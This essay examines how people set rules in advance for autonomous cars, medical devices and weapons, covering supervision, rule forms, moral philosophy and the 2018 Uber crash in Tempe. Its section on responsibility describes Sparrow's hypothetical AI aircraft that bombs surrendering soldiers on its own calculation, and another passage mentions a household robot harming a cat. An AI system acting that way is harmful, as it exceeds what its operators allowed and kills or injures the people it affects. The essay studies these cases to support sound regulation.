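# Driverless cars, medical AI and autonomous weapons: deciding in advance what machines may do when no one is supervising

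## Why machines decide without supervision, and what can be settled beforehand

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task, and makes the choices involved, without a person directing or approving each step. Driverless taxis are a familiar example. Other systems read medical images and return a diagnosis, deliver electric shocks to a failing heart, or find and attack targets in war. All of them make harm-relevant decisions, which are choices that change someone's risk of injury, illness or death. These include choices not to act, such as when a car does not brake for a pedestrian in front of it.

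Machines with some autonomy have long been used, mostly in places where little could go wrong. In *Engineering Moral Machines*, a report on a 2016 research seminar, Fisher, List and colleagues describe two traditional ways of keeping people safe from them. Engineers confined the machine to a controlled environment, as with automated trains and factory arms, or gave it very little power over its surroundings, as with robotic floor cleaners. Neither safeguard applies to a car in city traffic, so people have to determine what it may do in some other way, and they can do much of this before the car meets the situation. An advance rule is any limit, permission, threshold or required response that someone sets beforehand, whether in code, training and test requirements, a permit or law.

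### What "deciding" means for a machine

Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, call a system autonomous if it can make its own decisions and act on them without human supervision and control. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, object that machines never make decisions in any philosophically, ethically or legally relevant sense and only "execute processes". Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, would rule out "choose" and "act" as well. These philosophers worry about responsibility, because an agent in ethics and law is someone who can answer for a choice, and a missile cannot do that.

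When engineers say that a machine decides, they mean only that several outcomes are open and the machine's own processing of the data, rather than a person's instruction at the time, settles which one happens. A machine can do this without having a mind. Even a thermostat decides in this sense. Fisher and colleagues remark that one could credit it with the goal of a warm room, but its behaviour is so simple that there is no benefit in doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* is also neutral on whether machines have minds, and its discussion of how people use these systems would apply equally well if AI were merely the latest form of automation. But if the machine cannot answer for the outcome, only the people who built it, tested it, licensed it or switched it on could be held responsible.

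### Who can step in, and when

Safety depends on what a person can do about a machine's decision before it takes effect. A machine with a human "in the loop" waits for approval before acting. With a human "on the loop", it acts by itself while a person watches and can override it. Sometimes no one can intervene before a decision takes effect, because nobody is watching or the person watching lacks the time, information or controls.

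Wood and Rebera give the example of software that looks for threats in security footage and wrongly flags an unarmed person. If a guard decides what to do next, the guard checks the video, sees no weapon, and takes no action. If the same software is built into a weapon that attacks whatever it flags, and the weapon is out of radio range of its operator, nobody may be able to stop the attack once it has begun.

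A person can also be on the loop in name only. The supervisor may understand too little of the system, may be unable to follow every step, or may suffer from automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. Official categories do not capture this. SAE International, an engineering body, publishes the standard vocabulary for driving automation. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) classifies people by the role the design gives them, so a driver who ignores the road with adaptive cruise control switched on is still the driver. Close human supervision is stricter, because it requires a person with the time, information and means to change a particular decision before it takes effect.

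The most obvious reason machines act without human supervision is that some decisions must be made faster than a person can respond. Danger on the road can arise within tenths of a second, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on a 2026 inquiry into the remote staff who help driverless cars. Companies told the office that their average one-way signal delays ranged from about 100 milliseconds to at least 300. If a picture takes 150 milliseconds to reach a remote worker and the reply takes as long to come back, the signals alone take three tenths of a second, not counting the worker's reaction time.

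The number of decisions is another reason machines act without supervision. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had 3,000 robotaxis driving more than four million miles a week, and about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time. That is about one assistant for every 43 vehicles. The assistants answer requests from the cars but do not monitor them continuously.

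Communications also fail, sometimes because an enemy disrupts them. A drone pilot whose radio link is being jammed cannot see the aircraft's video feed or call it back. In other cases, qualified people are scarce or expensive. A rural clinic with no eye specialist cannot have one check every retinal photograph while the patient waits. With more money, a company could hire more assistants and a health service could train more specialists, but extra staff would not shorten human reaction time or get a signal through a jammer.

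### Level 4 and its equivalents

SAE's scale of driving automation runs from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full automation everywhere). At Level 2, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver stays fully responsible. At Level 3, the system drives, but a human must take over on request. Driverless taxis operate at Level 4. *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes a Level 4 system as fully responsible for driving within limited service areas, with no human driver needed.

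The scale leaves out automatic emergency braking because it steps in only for a moment and does not change the driver's role. But in that moment the system can make a decision that affects whether someone is harmed, and the driver has no time to veto it. A low level number therefore does not mean that a person supervises everything the car does.

Medicine and war have rough equivalents of Level 4. The general scale that Fisher and colleagues propose for all sectors includes "high autonomy", where a system performs all its planned functions under certain circumstances and the operator may safely leave it alone. A medical device reaches that level when it diagnoses or treats a defined group of patients without a clinician approving each result. For weapons, *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) reports that the most commonly cited definition is the US Defense Department's, which covers any weapon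 that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by its operator. This includes weapons that an operator can override, as long as they can attack without being told to. The definition has no equivalent of Level 4's limited service area. Lundgren and Wood point out that it is broad enough to include landmines, and diplomats still argue over the details.

A single autonomy label for a whole machine can be misleading. Military planners divide an attack into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), and a weapon may be autonomous in only some of them. Lundgren and Wood say that following a vehicle a soldier has already identified is much less fraught than finding it in the first place. Fisher and colleagues also distinguish the level of autonomy from its scope, meaning how much the machine does. The two can trade off, so a device that answers one question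 about one kind of image may work safely alone where a more capable system with a wider job could not.

### The forms an advance rule can take

Suppose a machine could take any action in a set X at a given moment. A rule about permissible conduct picks out a subset R(X), which contains the only actions the machine may take. Fisher and colleagues explain in their seminar report that the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List use such a function to represent moral theories. It can represent traffic law just as well.

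A prohibition removes a set of forbidden actions, P, so R(X) is everything in X that is not in P. Driving through a red light belongs in P. Some prohibitions can be broken in an emergency, as when a car briefly crosses to the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash. But German law, as Fisher and colleagues described it in 2020, forbade breaking the speed limit even in a life-threatening situation, because nobody is supposed to endanger one person to save another.

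With a list of permitted actions, by contrast, R(X) contains only the actions in X that are also on the list. A prescribing program restricted to a dozen named drugs has this kind of rule, as does a missile built to home in only on radar transmitters. The list excludes any action that nobody thought of, whereas a prohibition would allow it.

Either form can leave R(X) empty. Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics forbids a robot to harm people or let them come to harm, so it permits nothing when every option hurts somebody. Whoever writes the rules then has to rank the rules or name an action for that case.

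A numerical threshold lets a machine compare a value with a fixed number instead of judging a matter of degree. One proposed amendment to the UN's 2026 rules for driverless vehicles, listed on GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* page, would set a deceleration threshold of 4 metres per second squared; a car slowing at that rate from 50 kilometres an hour stops in about 3.5 seconds and 24 metres. Other thresholds set how probable something must be before software acts. Suppose a program puts the probability of disease at p, and its makers count a missed case as a harm of m and a false alarm as a harm of f. Referring the patient to a doctor has an expected harm of (1 − p)f, and not referring has an expected harm of pm, so referral is better whenever p is greater than f/(f + m). The threshold therefore depends on a judgement about how bad each error is, and someone who thinks a miss nine times as bad as a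 false alarm should set it at 0.1.

A limit on the operating domain restricts the places and conditions in which a system may work and the users it may serve. For cars, the National Academies' definition covers environment, geography, time of day and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. For a medical device, the domain is mostly defined by the type of patient, and for a weapon it might be an area of ground and a period of hours. A machine can leave its domain without moving, for instance when a snowstorm arrives. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* therefore concludes that a safety argument that relies on a car's domain is valid only if the car has some strategy for staying inside it.

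That strategy usually ends in a fallback action, which is what the system does when it fails, is unsure or reaches the edge of its domain. Car engineers use the term "minimal risk condition", which BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020) defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the car cannot complete its trip. According to drafting notes for the UN rules, on GlobalAutoRegs, the requirements specify when a car must reach this condition but not how. The car might stop in its current lane, on the shoulder, at a motorway exit or in the nearest parking space, and these are not equally safe. Stopping is also not safe for every machine, since an implant that stops treating a heart may kill the patient.

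The last form is a duty to escalate, a rule that bars the machine from settling certain cases alone and requires it to pass them to a person. A Level 3 car escalates to its driver, and a diagnostic device can send an unreadable image to a specialist. Waymo's cars send questions to remote assistants, although the driving software may use or reject the answer. None of the seven companies that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned would disclose how often its cars need such help. Escalation also requires that a person be available. Several of the companies said that, as a fallback, their cars typically pull off the road if they cannot reach an assistant in time.

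### Rules for software that nobody wrote line by line

Typical industrial robots follow a script, with minimal sensing and no learning, so a programmer who wants to forbid a movement can find the relevant line of code and change it. For much of the software in driverless cars and diagnostic devices, developers instead assemble a large set of examples, and a training procedure adjusts the numerical weights in a network until its outputs fit them. The trained network has no line of code that a programmer could change to forbid an action. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that the programmer does not really know which patterns in the data the finished system uses. Wood and Rebera add that a large network has too many weights and connections for even an expert to inspect in practice.

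A rule set in advance can still limit the actions that learned software takes. Engineers place a separate, conventionally written program between the learned software and the brakes, the dose or the trigger. This program checks each proposed action and blocks those the rule forbids. Because people wrote the checker, they can in principle prove mathematically that it does what they intended, a process called formal verification.

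How much the check achieves depends on what it can measure. Instruments can measure speed, position and dose. "Do not attack civilians" is harder to check because the label "civilian" probably comes from the learned software itself. If the label is wrong, the weapon will attack a civilian even if the checker works perfectly. In a related example from Fisher and colleagues, a car may exceed the speed limit because it has the wrong figure for the limit, or because its software has calculated that briefly speeding up is the only way to avoid an accident. These two causes look the same from the roadside but require different repairs.

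The other approach is to set requirements that the software must meet before anyone may use it. The UN rules for driverless vehicles, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, rely heavily on this. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and its manufacturer must support that with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. Monitoring and reporting continue after release. UN News expected the rules to enter into force within about a month, but The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The manufacturer's evidence goes into a "safety case", which the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough for the market, rather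 than a single bright-line measure of performance.

Tests of learned software estimate how often it fails. If each mile carries an independent chance q of some failure, the probability of driving n miles without one is (1 − q)ⁿ, which drops below 5 per cent once n reaches about 3/q. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the failure happens less than once in a million miles therefore requires about three million miles without one, in conditions like those the car will later drive in.

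A test result applies only to the version tested. Developers may retrain a model within months or even weeks, and Wood and Rebera warn that a new version can replace the old one before anyone has finished reviewing it. Software that keeps learning while in use is even harder to test. Lundgren and Wood think that a weapon that does this almost certainly could not go through the testing that armed forces must complete before fielding it, and that using one would probably be illegal.

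## The argument for deciding in advance, and the objections to it

People can limit what a machine does before they switch it on, even when they cannot read its software line by line. The argument that they ought to do so runs as follows:

1. An autonomous system will meet situations in which its behaviour changes someone's risk of harm, and no person will be able to decide for it in time.
2. What it does then depends on how people designed, trained and configured it.
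3. It will do something in those situations even if its makers never considered them, so leaving a situation out of the rules is also a choice about what happens in it.
4. People who choose beforehand can deliberate, test the result and publish it, and others can find out who made the choice.
5. The people who build, license or deploy the machine should therefore decide in advance what it may and may not do.

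The conclusion also depends on a moral assumption few people would reject, that anyone who exposes others to a serious risk owes them some care in how they do it.

Machines will clearly sometimes have to act alone, because of signal delays, thin staffing and jammed radio links. It is less obvious that leaving a situation out of their instructions counts as a choice, since people usually judge a failure to act more leniently than an action. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a car that gives its driver ten seconds to take control when it meets something it cannot handle. If the driver does not respond, the car flashes its lights, slows down and stops. One day it detects a stationary car only eight seconds ahead, too late for the handover, so the software steers into the safety fence and injures the driver. He complains that the car harmed him, and that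 with a warning he could have swerved around the obstacle. Had the car done nothing, the collision would have injured both drivers much more severely. If an engineer had written only the ten-second rule and never thought about this case, the car would still have been counting down when it hit the obstacle.

Whether the car harmed Bob depends on what the crash is compared with. Beckers and colleagues allow omissions to be causes, and they define harm, roughly, as causing an outcome with a lower utility than some default. The crash into the fence harmed Bob if the default is that he gets home unhurt, but not if the default is the collision that would otherwise have happened. They expect similar disputes in hospitals. Suppose a system that reads brain scans better than doctors do overlooks an operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares this with what a doctor would probably have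 seen, while the hospital says that using the system was the best policy overall. A regulator could settle which comparison counts before any hospital buys the system, when nobody yet knows which side of a dispute they will be on.

Deciding beforehand also lets people examine many rules together. Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, propose testing a designer's if-then rules by asking whether the reason for an action would still make sense if everyone with that reason acted on it. Their example is a self-driving ambulance with a rule to use its siren on non-emergency trips from one particular place to another between 9 and 10 am, because this saves time. A rule this narrow passes the test because it would hardly affect how other drivers behave. But the designer has written a similar rule for every pair of places and every hour. Together, these rules amount to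 using the siren whenever it saves time, and if all ambulances did that, drivers would ignore sirens. Someone could notice this problem by reading the whole set of rules, but not by watching one ambulance.

In another of Hooker and Kim's examples, a nursing-home robot tells the nurses when a patient refuses a drug that prevents disorientation. Nurses keep disoriented patients indoors, so the report could stop the patient from going out as planned. Hooker and Kim would have the robot report a refusal only if the patient agreed to such reports when moving into the home. Staff need to ask for that consent early, because a patient who has skipped the drug may no longer be able to give it.

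### Should the machine do what a person ought to do?

The designer still has to decide which rule to write. The simplest proposal is that the machine should do whatever a person ought to do in its place. Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, call this the Reduction to Acts Thesis and reject it. In their formulation, people may program a machine to perform an act of type A in situation C if and only if an impartial human may perform A in C.

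A car has no obligations, which is a problem for the intuitive thesis that the right option is the same for a car and a driver who face the same options with the same consequences. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson remarked that a toaster ought to toast bread. Francis and Karhu point out that, in this sense, a weapon ought to fire on any properly authorised order, even at an innocent civilian, although its human operator ought not to. The obligations belong to people such as the programmer, whose task differs from driving. A driver brakes once, whereas a programmer who writes a braking rule gives the car a disposition to brake, which may operate many times or never.

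Other people can learn about a disposition and change their behaviour because of it. Francis and Karhu imagine a police force that replaces its hostage negotiators with robots and announces that in any hostage-taking they will immediately kill both kidnappers and hostages. If this deters kidnappers, they think, it may well be permissible to program the robots this way, although it would be wrong for an officer to order such an attack during an actual kidnapping. But if negotiators lose 5 per cent of hostages, the robots would save hostages' lives overall only by preventing more than 95 per cent of hostage-takings. The robots could also kill everyone in a building because of a false alarm or a kidnapper who had not heard the announcement.

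### The medical robot

Programmers also know less than someone on the spot, and a medical example from Francis and Karhu shows how this can matter morally. Three unconscious patients with the same rare disease, Ali, Bianca and Annabelle, have blood types A, B and AB respectively. The disease will reach an A, B or AB stage, each equally likely, and the stage will be the same for all three. Each stage is harmless to the patient with the matching blood type and kills the other two. A drug would cure those two but kill the patient who would have lived. A robot can give the drug to all three or to none.

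| Stage the disease reaches | Who dies without the drug | Who dies with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| A | Bianca and Annabelle | Ali |
| B | Ali and Annabelle | Bianca |
| AB | Ali and Bianca | Annabelle |

Each patient dies in two of the three rows without the drug and in one of the three with it. The drug therefore cuts each patient's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3, and whatever the stage, one person dies instead of two.

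Now suppose a doctor controls the robot and knows that the disease has reached the A stage. Giving the drug means killing Ali, who is in no danger, to save Bianca and Annabelle. Most people would balk at that, including many who would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. If the doctor has to decide without knowing the stage, giving the drug seems permissible, because it halves everyone's risk. A programmer who must set the robot irrevocably before the disease progresses is in the same position as that uninformed doctor, and so may program it to give the drug. When the robot acts, its screen will show the stage, and a person who read the screen and then gave the drug would act wrongly. If both judgements are right, the Reduction to Acts Thesis is false. Utilitarians avoid this conclusion because they would give the drug even knowing it would kill Ali.

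An opponent can reply that the programmer's ignorance doesn't justify giving the drug, because the programmer knows it will kill somebody who would have lived. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve defend a general rule of this kind, the Principle of Full Information. Under this principle, if you know that you would rightly rank one option above another in every possible state of the world, you should rank them that way now. The disease has three possible stages, and a fully informed doctor ought to withhold the drug at each of them, so by this principle the programmer ought to withhold it too.

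Francis and Karhu answer that people with ordinary moral views cannot consistently accept the Principle of Full Information. Most people think that preventing one death matters more than preventing any number of headaches. Yet delivering millions of aspirin tablets puts extra vehicles on the road, and a few people are bound to die as a result. Anyone who knew who would die would have to stop the deliveries, so the principle implies that everyone should want to stop them now, but hardly anyone does.

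They also argue directly for giving the drug. They replace it with three drugs, each of which affects only one patient. Ali's drug cuts his risk from 2/3 to 1/3. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious cancer patient at those odds, so a doctor may give Ali his drug, and the same goes for Bianca and Annabelle. Giving all three doses has exactly the same effect as giving everyone the original drug. The Principle of Full Information does not forbid any single dose, because Ali's drug saves him at the B and AB stages and harms him only at the A stage. It forbids only the three doses together, which is odd for a principle of rationality.

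This is a good argument, but it depends on the odds favouring each patient. If p is the probability that the stage will match a patient's blood type, that patient's risk is 1 − p without the drug and p with it, so the drug helps only patients whose p is below one half. If the A stage is 80 per cent likely and the other two are 10 per cent each, the drug raises Ali's risk from 20 to 80 per cent and lowers Bianca's and Annabelle's from 90 to 10. It still halves the number of deaths, but it is not in Ali's interest. Rules for cars may be closer to this version, because passengers and pedestrians do not face the same risks.

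Serving everyone's interests in advance is also not always enough to justify a rule. A community might fit its ambulances with automatic brakes that do not stop for a pedestrian when stopping would kill more people on board than it would save. Each resident might be safer overall, yet the policy seems wrong. Francis and Karhu cite this case themselves and claim only that serving everyone's interests in advance gives a rule some justification.

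### Can a machine do what would be wrong at the time?

The philosopher Johann Frick thinks delegating a killing to a machine cannot make the killing acceptable. He holds that people may adopt a procedure only if they could justify what happens at each stage, at that time, to each person it affects, and he counts a programmed machine's actions as stages. He imagines a doctor who could start an automatic process that picks ten out of a hundred paralysed children by lottery, performs lethal experiments on them and uses the results to cure the other ninety. Each child might have reason to accept a 90 per cent chance of a cure, but Frick thinks starting the process would be wrong because no one could justify the experiments to the ten.

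Francis and Karhu reply that nobody is acting after the doctor starts the process, so there is no further action to justify. They then change the example so that a button kills ten random children at once, doctors study the bodies to cure the rest, and no child objects to this use of their body. The later experiments are now easy to justify, so the procedure should pass Frick's test, yet it seems as bad as before. Something else must therefore make it wrong, perhaps that it kills children to use their bodies.

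A harder problem arises when someone can still override the machine. A doctor who learns that the drug will kill Ali ought to stop the robot, and a programmer who foresees this has no reason to write the rule. Francis and Karhu can avoid the problem by limiting their claim to cases where nobody will be able to intervene. They also suggest that once a fair rule is in place, people might be entitled not to override it, much as they would honour a lottery after the draw. Suppose ten people can either receive ten units of some good each, or divide it so that eight receive twelve units and two receive five. A lottery for the unequal shares gives everyone an expected 10.6 units, and sharing equally after the draw would defeat its purpose. Even so, a rule that departs from what a person should do on the spot is easiest to defend where close human supervision is impossible.

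### Rare situations and large fleets

Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves (2017) also think machines may follow different rules from people. According to *Robot Ethics 2.0*, a review in The Philosophers' Magazine of the book containing their chapter, they argue that robots are not really moral agents, so an ethics for robots should look only at consequences. They add that this does not make it permissible for humans, who are moral agents, to build such robots.

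One of their arguments, which Francis and Karhu discuss, concerns probability. It may be wrong to kill one person to cure a billion headaches, but acceptable to impose a 0.01 per cent chance of death on that person for a 0.01 per cent chance of curing them. This could be true if, as the probabilities fall, the reasons for providing the benefit weaken in proportion but the moral barrier against causing the harm weakens faster. A programmer could then be justified in letting a car override somebody's rights in a situation that it would almost certainly never meet.

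Francis and Karhu doubt that harms and benefits differ in this way, but their more practical reply is that a situation unlikely for any one car can be very likely across a fleet. If each car has a 0.01 per cent chance of meeting the situation and a company sells 100,000 cars, the probability that none of them meets it is 0.9999 to the power of 100,000, or about 0.0045 per cent. The company should expect about ten such cases. Even with only 7,000 cars, the odds are slightly better than even that at least one will meet it. One car's owner might reasonably ignore the possibility, but a manufacturer or regulator writes the rule for the whole fleet and should assume the situation will happen.

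### Human permissions and excuses

Programmers may also have to forbid machines to do things that people may do. Under ordinary morality, people may refuse to die to save five strangers, but it does not follow that a carmaker may program a car to save its passenger by killing five pedestrians. A government that sets the rule has to count every citizen's life equally. A soldier who shoots a civilian in terror or confusion may deserve little blame, but engineers who spend months designing a weapon do not have that excuse if they program it to shoot in the same circumstances. That is a reason to hold autonomous weapons to stricter rules than the soldiers they replace.

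Some human prohibitions may seem not to apply to machines. Many people think it wrong to push someone off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would kill five others, partly because of the pusher's attitude to the victim. A robot has no attitudes, so if the wrong lay entirely in the attitude, people could get around the prohibition by sending a robot to do the pushing. The obvious remedy is to base the rule on the rights of the person on the bridge, who dies whether a human or a robot does the pushing. A rule against attacking civilians can protect them in the same way, regardless of the attacker's attitude, if it has one.

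### Judgement that nobody can write down

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, object to autonomous weapons on grounds that better technology would not remove. Their first objection, as John Danaher's *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) lays it out, is that a machine could exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement could be reduced to a list of principles, and it can't be. They draw on the philosopher John McDowell, who held that any moral code, however subtle, would sometimes give answers that seem wrong if applied mechanically.

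Fisher and colleagues' seminar report discusses an example from T. M. Scanlon that shows how hard it is to write moral rules in advance. Jones is trapped under electrical equipment in a television station and is getting painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup broadcast for fifteen minutes, and his injury will not get worse if they wait until the match ends. To write a rule for this case, a programmer would have to decide whether the number of viewers matters, how much pain is too much, and what else might count. Fisher and colleagues conclude that no complete formalisation of common-sense morality exists. Written law does not solve the problem either. Schieman argues in *LAWS and the Law* that a machine following the laws of war would have to handle different kinds of rules, interpret words whose meanings vary, and reason about a situation as a whole.

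Danaher replies that a machine might learn from many sample cases, without anyone writing out the principles. But somebody has to supply the right answers for those cases, and Fisher and colleagues note that even moral philosophers disagree about them. A system trained this way may also be unable to explain its choices.

Danaher's other reply compares the results of a soldier with sound moral judgement, who picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, with those of a machine with no moral judgement, which does so 5 per cent of the time. The figures are invented, but it would be strange to prefer the soldier. Purves and colleagues concede some of this and rely instead on a second objection, that those who fight must act for the right reasons. It is hard to see how that helps the victims. Purves and Jenkins, one of those colleagues, later wrote with Skerker in *Autonomous Weapons Systems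 and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter morally whether a machine or a human kills a combatant.

The better reply, for setting advance rules, is that the machine does not need moral judgement if people have used theirs beforehand. Let M(X) be the set of actions that are morally permissible in situation X, and R(X), as before, the set that the rule permits. McDowell argues that no code makes R(X) equal to M(X) in every situation. Safe use requires only that, within the operating domain, R(X) always contains at least one action and never contains one outside M(X). A prescribing program can meet this condition by turning away many patients whom it could have treated safely. The "ethical governor", a proposed program that would block a weapon from making unlawful attacks, relies on the same idea.

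Caution can also do harm, since some of the patients turned away will go untreated. In some situations, every simple rule, including a rule to do nothing, is sometimes badly wrong. Amanda Sharkey, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, thinks it is more responsible to keep robots out of situations that demand moral competence. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, think that robots will inevitably enter such situations, so people should continue, responsibly, to develop machines with moral skills. Sharkey's position fits current technology better, and it is itself a rule set in advance that restricts the operating domain.

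### Situations that nobody foresaw

Designers who reason carefully can still miss something. Hooker and Kim mention a household robot that puts its owner's cat in the microwave to prepare dinner. A designer might never think to forbid that, but a list of permitted foods would rule it out. A fallback action or a duty to escalate can also cover situations that the designer could not have foreseen.

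This does not fully answer the objection. The list fails if the robot's software mistakes the cat for a chicken, and a fallback action helps only if something triggers it. Advance rules will sometimes fail, but leaving the gaps unfilled would not necessarily be better, because the machine will still do something when it reaches one.

Engineers have long set standards for events that they cannot predict individually. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the example of a bridge. Officials specify that it must stand for, say, 100 years, at temperatures from −20 to +50°C, through earthquakes of magnitude 5.0, and carrying vehicles of up to 5 tons. Simpson and Müller call the required reliability a "tolerance level". Setting it means weighing the expense of a stronger bridge against the harm from a collapse, and considering who would bear each. If a once-in-300-years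 flood destroys the bridge, there may be nobody to blame, because the money for a stronger one could have done more good elsewhere.

Some products need a statistical limit, such as no more than one case of hallucinations per thousand patients for a malaria drug. Regulators have to look at everyone who took the drug to check this, because one patient's case does not show the rate. Similarly, a single robotaxi crash may reveal a fault, but it cannot by itself show whether the company's fleet is as safe as the rules require.

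### Who answers for the harm

Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer Robots* that nobody could be held responsible for what sufficiently autonomous weapons do. In his example, an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. It has not malfunctioned or misidentified them, but may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human who did this would face a war-crimes charge.

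Sparrow considers three candidates for blame and rejects them all. The designers built the machine to learn and to act in ways they could not predict. The commander did not order the killing, any more than an officer orders the crimes of a disobedient soldier. And nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. Sparrow thinks that this rules out such weapons, because fighting justly requires that someone be answerable for each death. He says that killing people when no one is answerable treats them like vermin, and that their families are entitled to know who was responsible and why they died. He predicts that requiring a human to approve each attack would solve the problem only for a while, because the military pressures that favour robots also favour letting them fire without waiting for approval.

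The argument applies only to machines whose choices are their own in a strong sense. Sparrow accepts that ordinary "fire and forget" weapons, which pursue a target by themselves to a limited extent, raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. For anything in between, Simpson and Müller argue convincingly that the people who deploy the machine can be held responsible. An adult who gives a learner the car keys and leaves them to drive alone is negligent, even if the learner is partly competent. Commanders who arm children are responsible for the killings that follow, even though the children make some decisions for themselves. Likewise, someone who deploys a weapon whose behaviour they cannot predict can be held responsible for that choice.

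Advance rules make it easier to say who is responsible. If an engineer builds below the required standard, the engineer is responsible, and the inspector who passed the work probably is too. If a user takes the machine outside its published limits, the user is responsible. If everyone meets a legal standard that was too lax, Simpson and Müller think it at least plausible that responsibility falls on the public that set it. In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman also thinks that existing moral ideas about war are enough to assign blame for wrongful killings by autonomous weapons.

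A smaller gap in responsibility remains where the machine met a reasonable standard and killed someone anyway. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the machines do. This would give the victims' families somebody to confront and could secure them compensation. It may not make punishment fair, because volunteering to take the blame for a death is different from deserving it. But few people would choose a weapon that killed more civilians just because someone could be prosecuted for the deaths.

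Simpson and Müller accept that some deaths may have nobody to blame. They think the crucial question is whether a weapon redistributes risk fairly, and that governments have a duty to regulate its design and manufacture accordingly. The total number of deaths doesn't answer that question, because a weapon could save many of the attacker's own soldiers while making civilians less safe. Those civilians would be in the position Ali was in when the A stage was 80 per cent likely.

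## Two crashes traced to preset behaviour: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

Leaving a situation out of a machine's rules can be a choice about what happens in it, and investigators can sometimes find that choice after an accident. They did in Tempe, Arizona, where a test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk, and Uber's software made almost no provision for people who do that. The fault was different in San Francisco in October 2023, when a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet during a manoeuvre its designers had meant as a safety measure.

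### Tempe: 5.6 seconds

Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own sensors and driving software and was testing it on an 11.2-mile loop, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March, the car was approaching Herzberg at about 44 mph on a dry, lit road with a 45 mph limit. Its radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away, and with hard braking the car could have stopped in 2.1 seconds.

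Uber's software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other". It then gave the object a goal typical of its class, which for a vehicle in a traffic lane was normally to continue along that lane. It combined the goal with the object's recorded positions to predict a path. But whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. Objects in the "other" class had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary.

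| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
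| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

All this time Herzberg was walking across the road from the car's left to its right. A few successive positions would have shown the sideways movement, but the software discarded them each time it gave her a new label. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to form, the goal the software assigned with it was wrong, because she was not travelling along the lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer right around what it treated as a stationary object, which was the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked. The car had slowed slightly by then, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

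The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because the software did not assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. For those pedestrians, it could predict a crossing only from their measured movement, and only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

Uber knew that people crossed roads in this way. Its test drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and their training included motorised pedestrian dummies. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The company had prepared its drivers for jaywalking but left it out of its software, presumably because it expected the drivers to deal with it.

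### The built-in delay

Once the software had recognised the danger, another preset rule could delay braking. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, or until the driver took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not warn the driver when this second began. If braking within the limits could still prevent a collision after the delay, the car braked. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to make a crash less severe.

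Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms. The worry was reasonable, because a test car that brakes violently for hazards that aren't there can cause a crash. But the rule relied on a person being ready to act whenever the software withheld braking.

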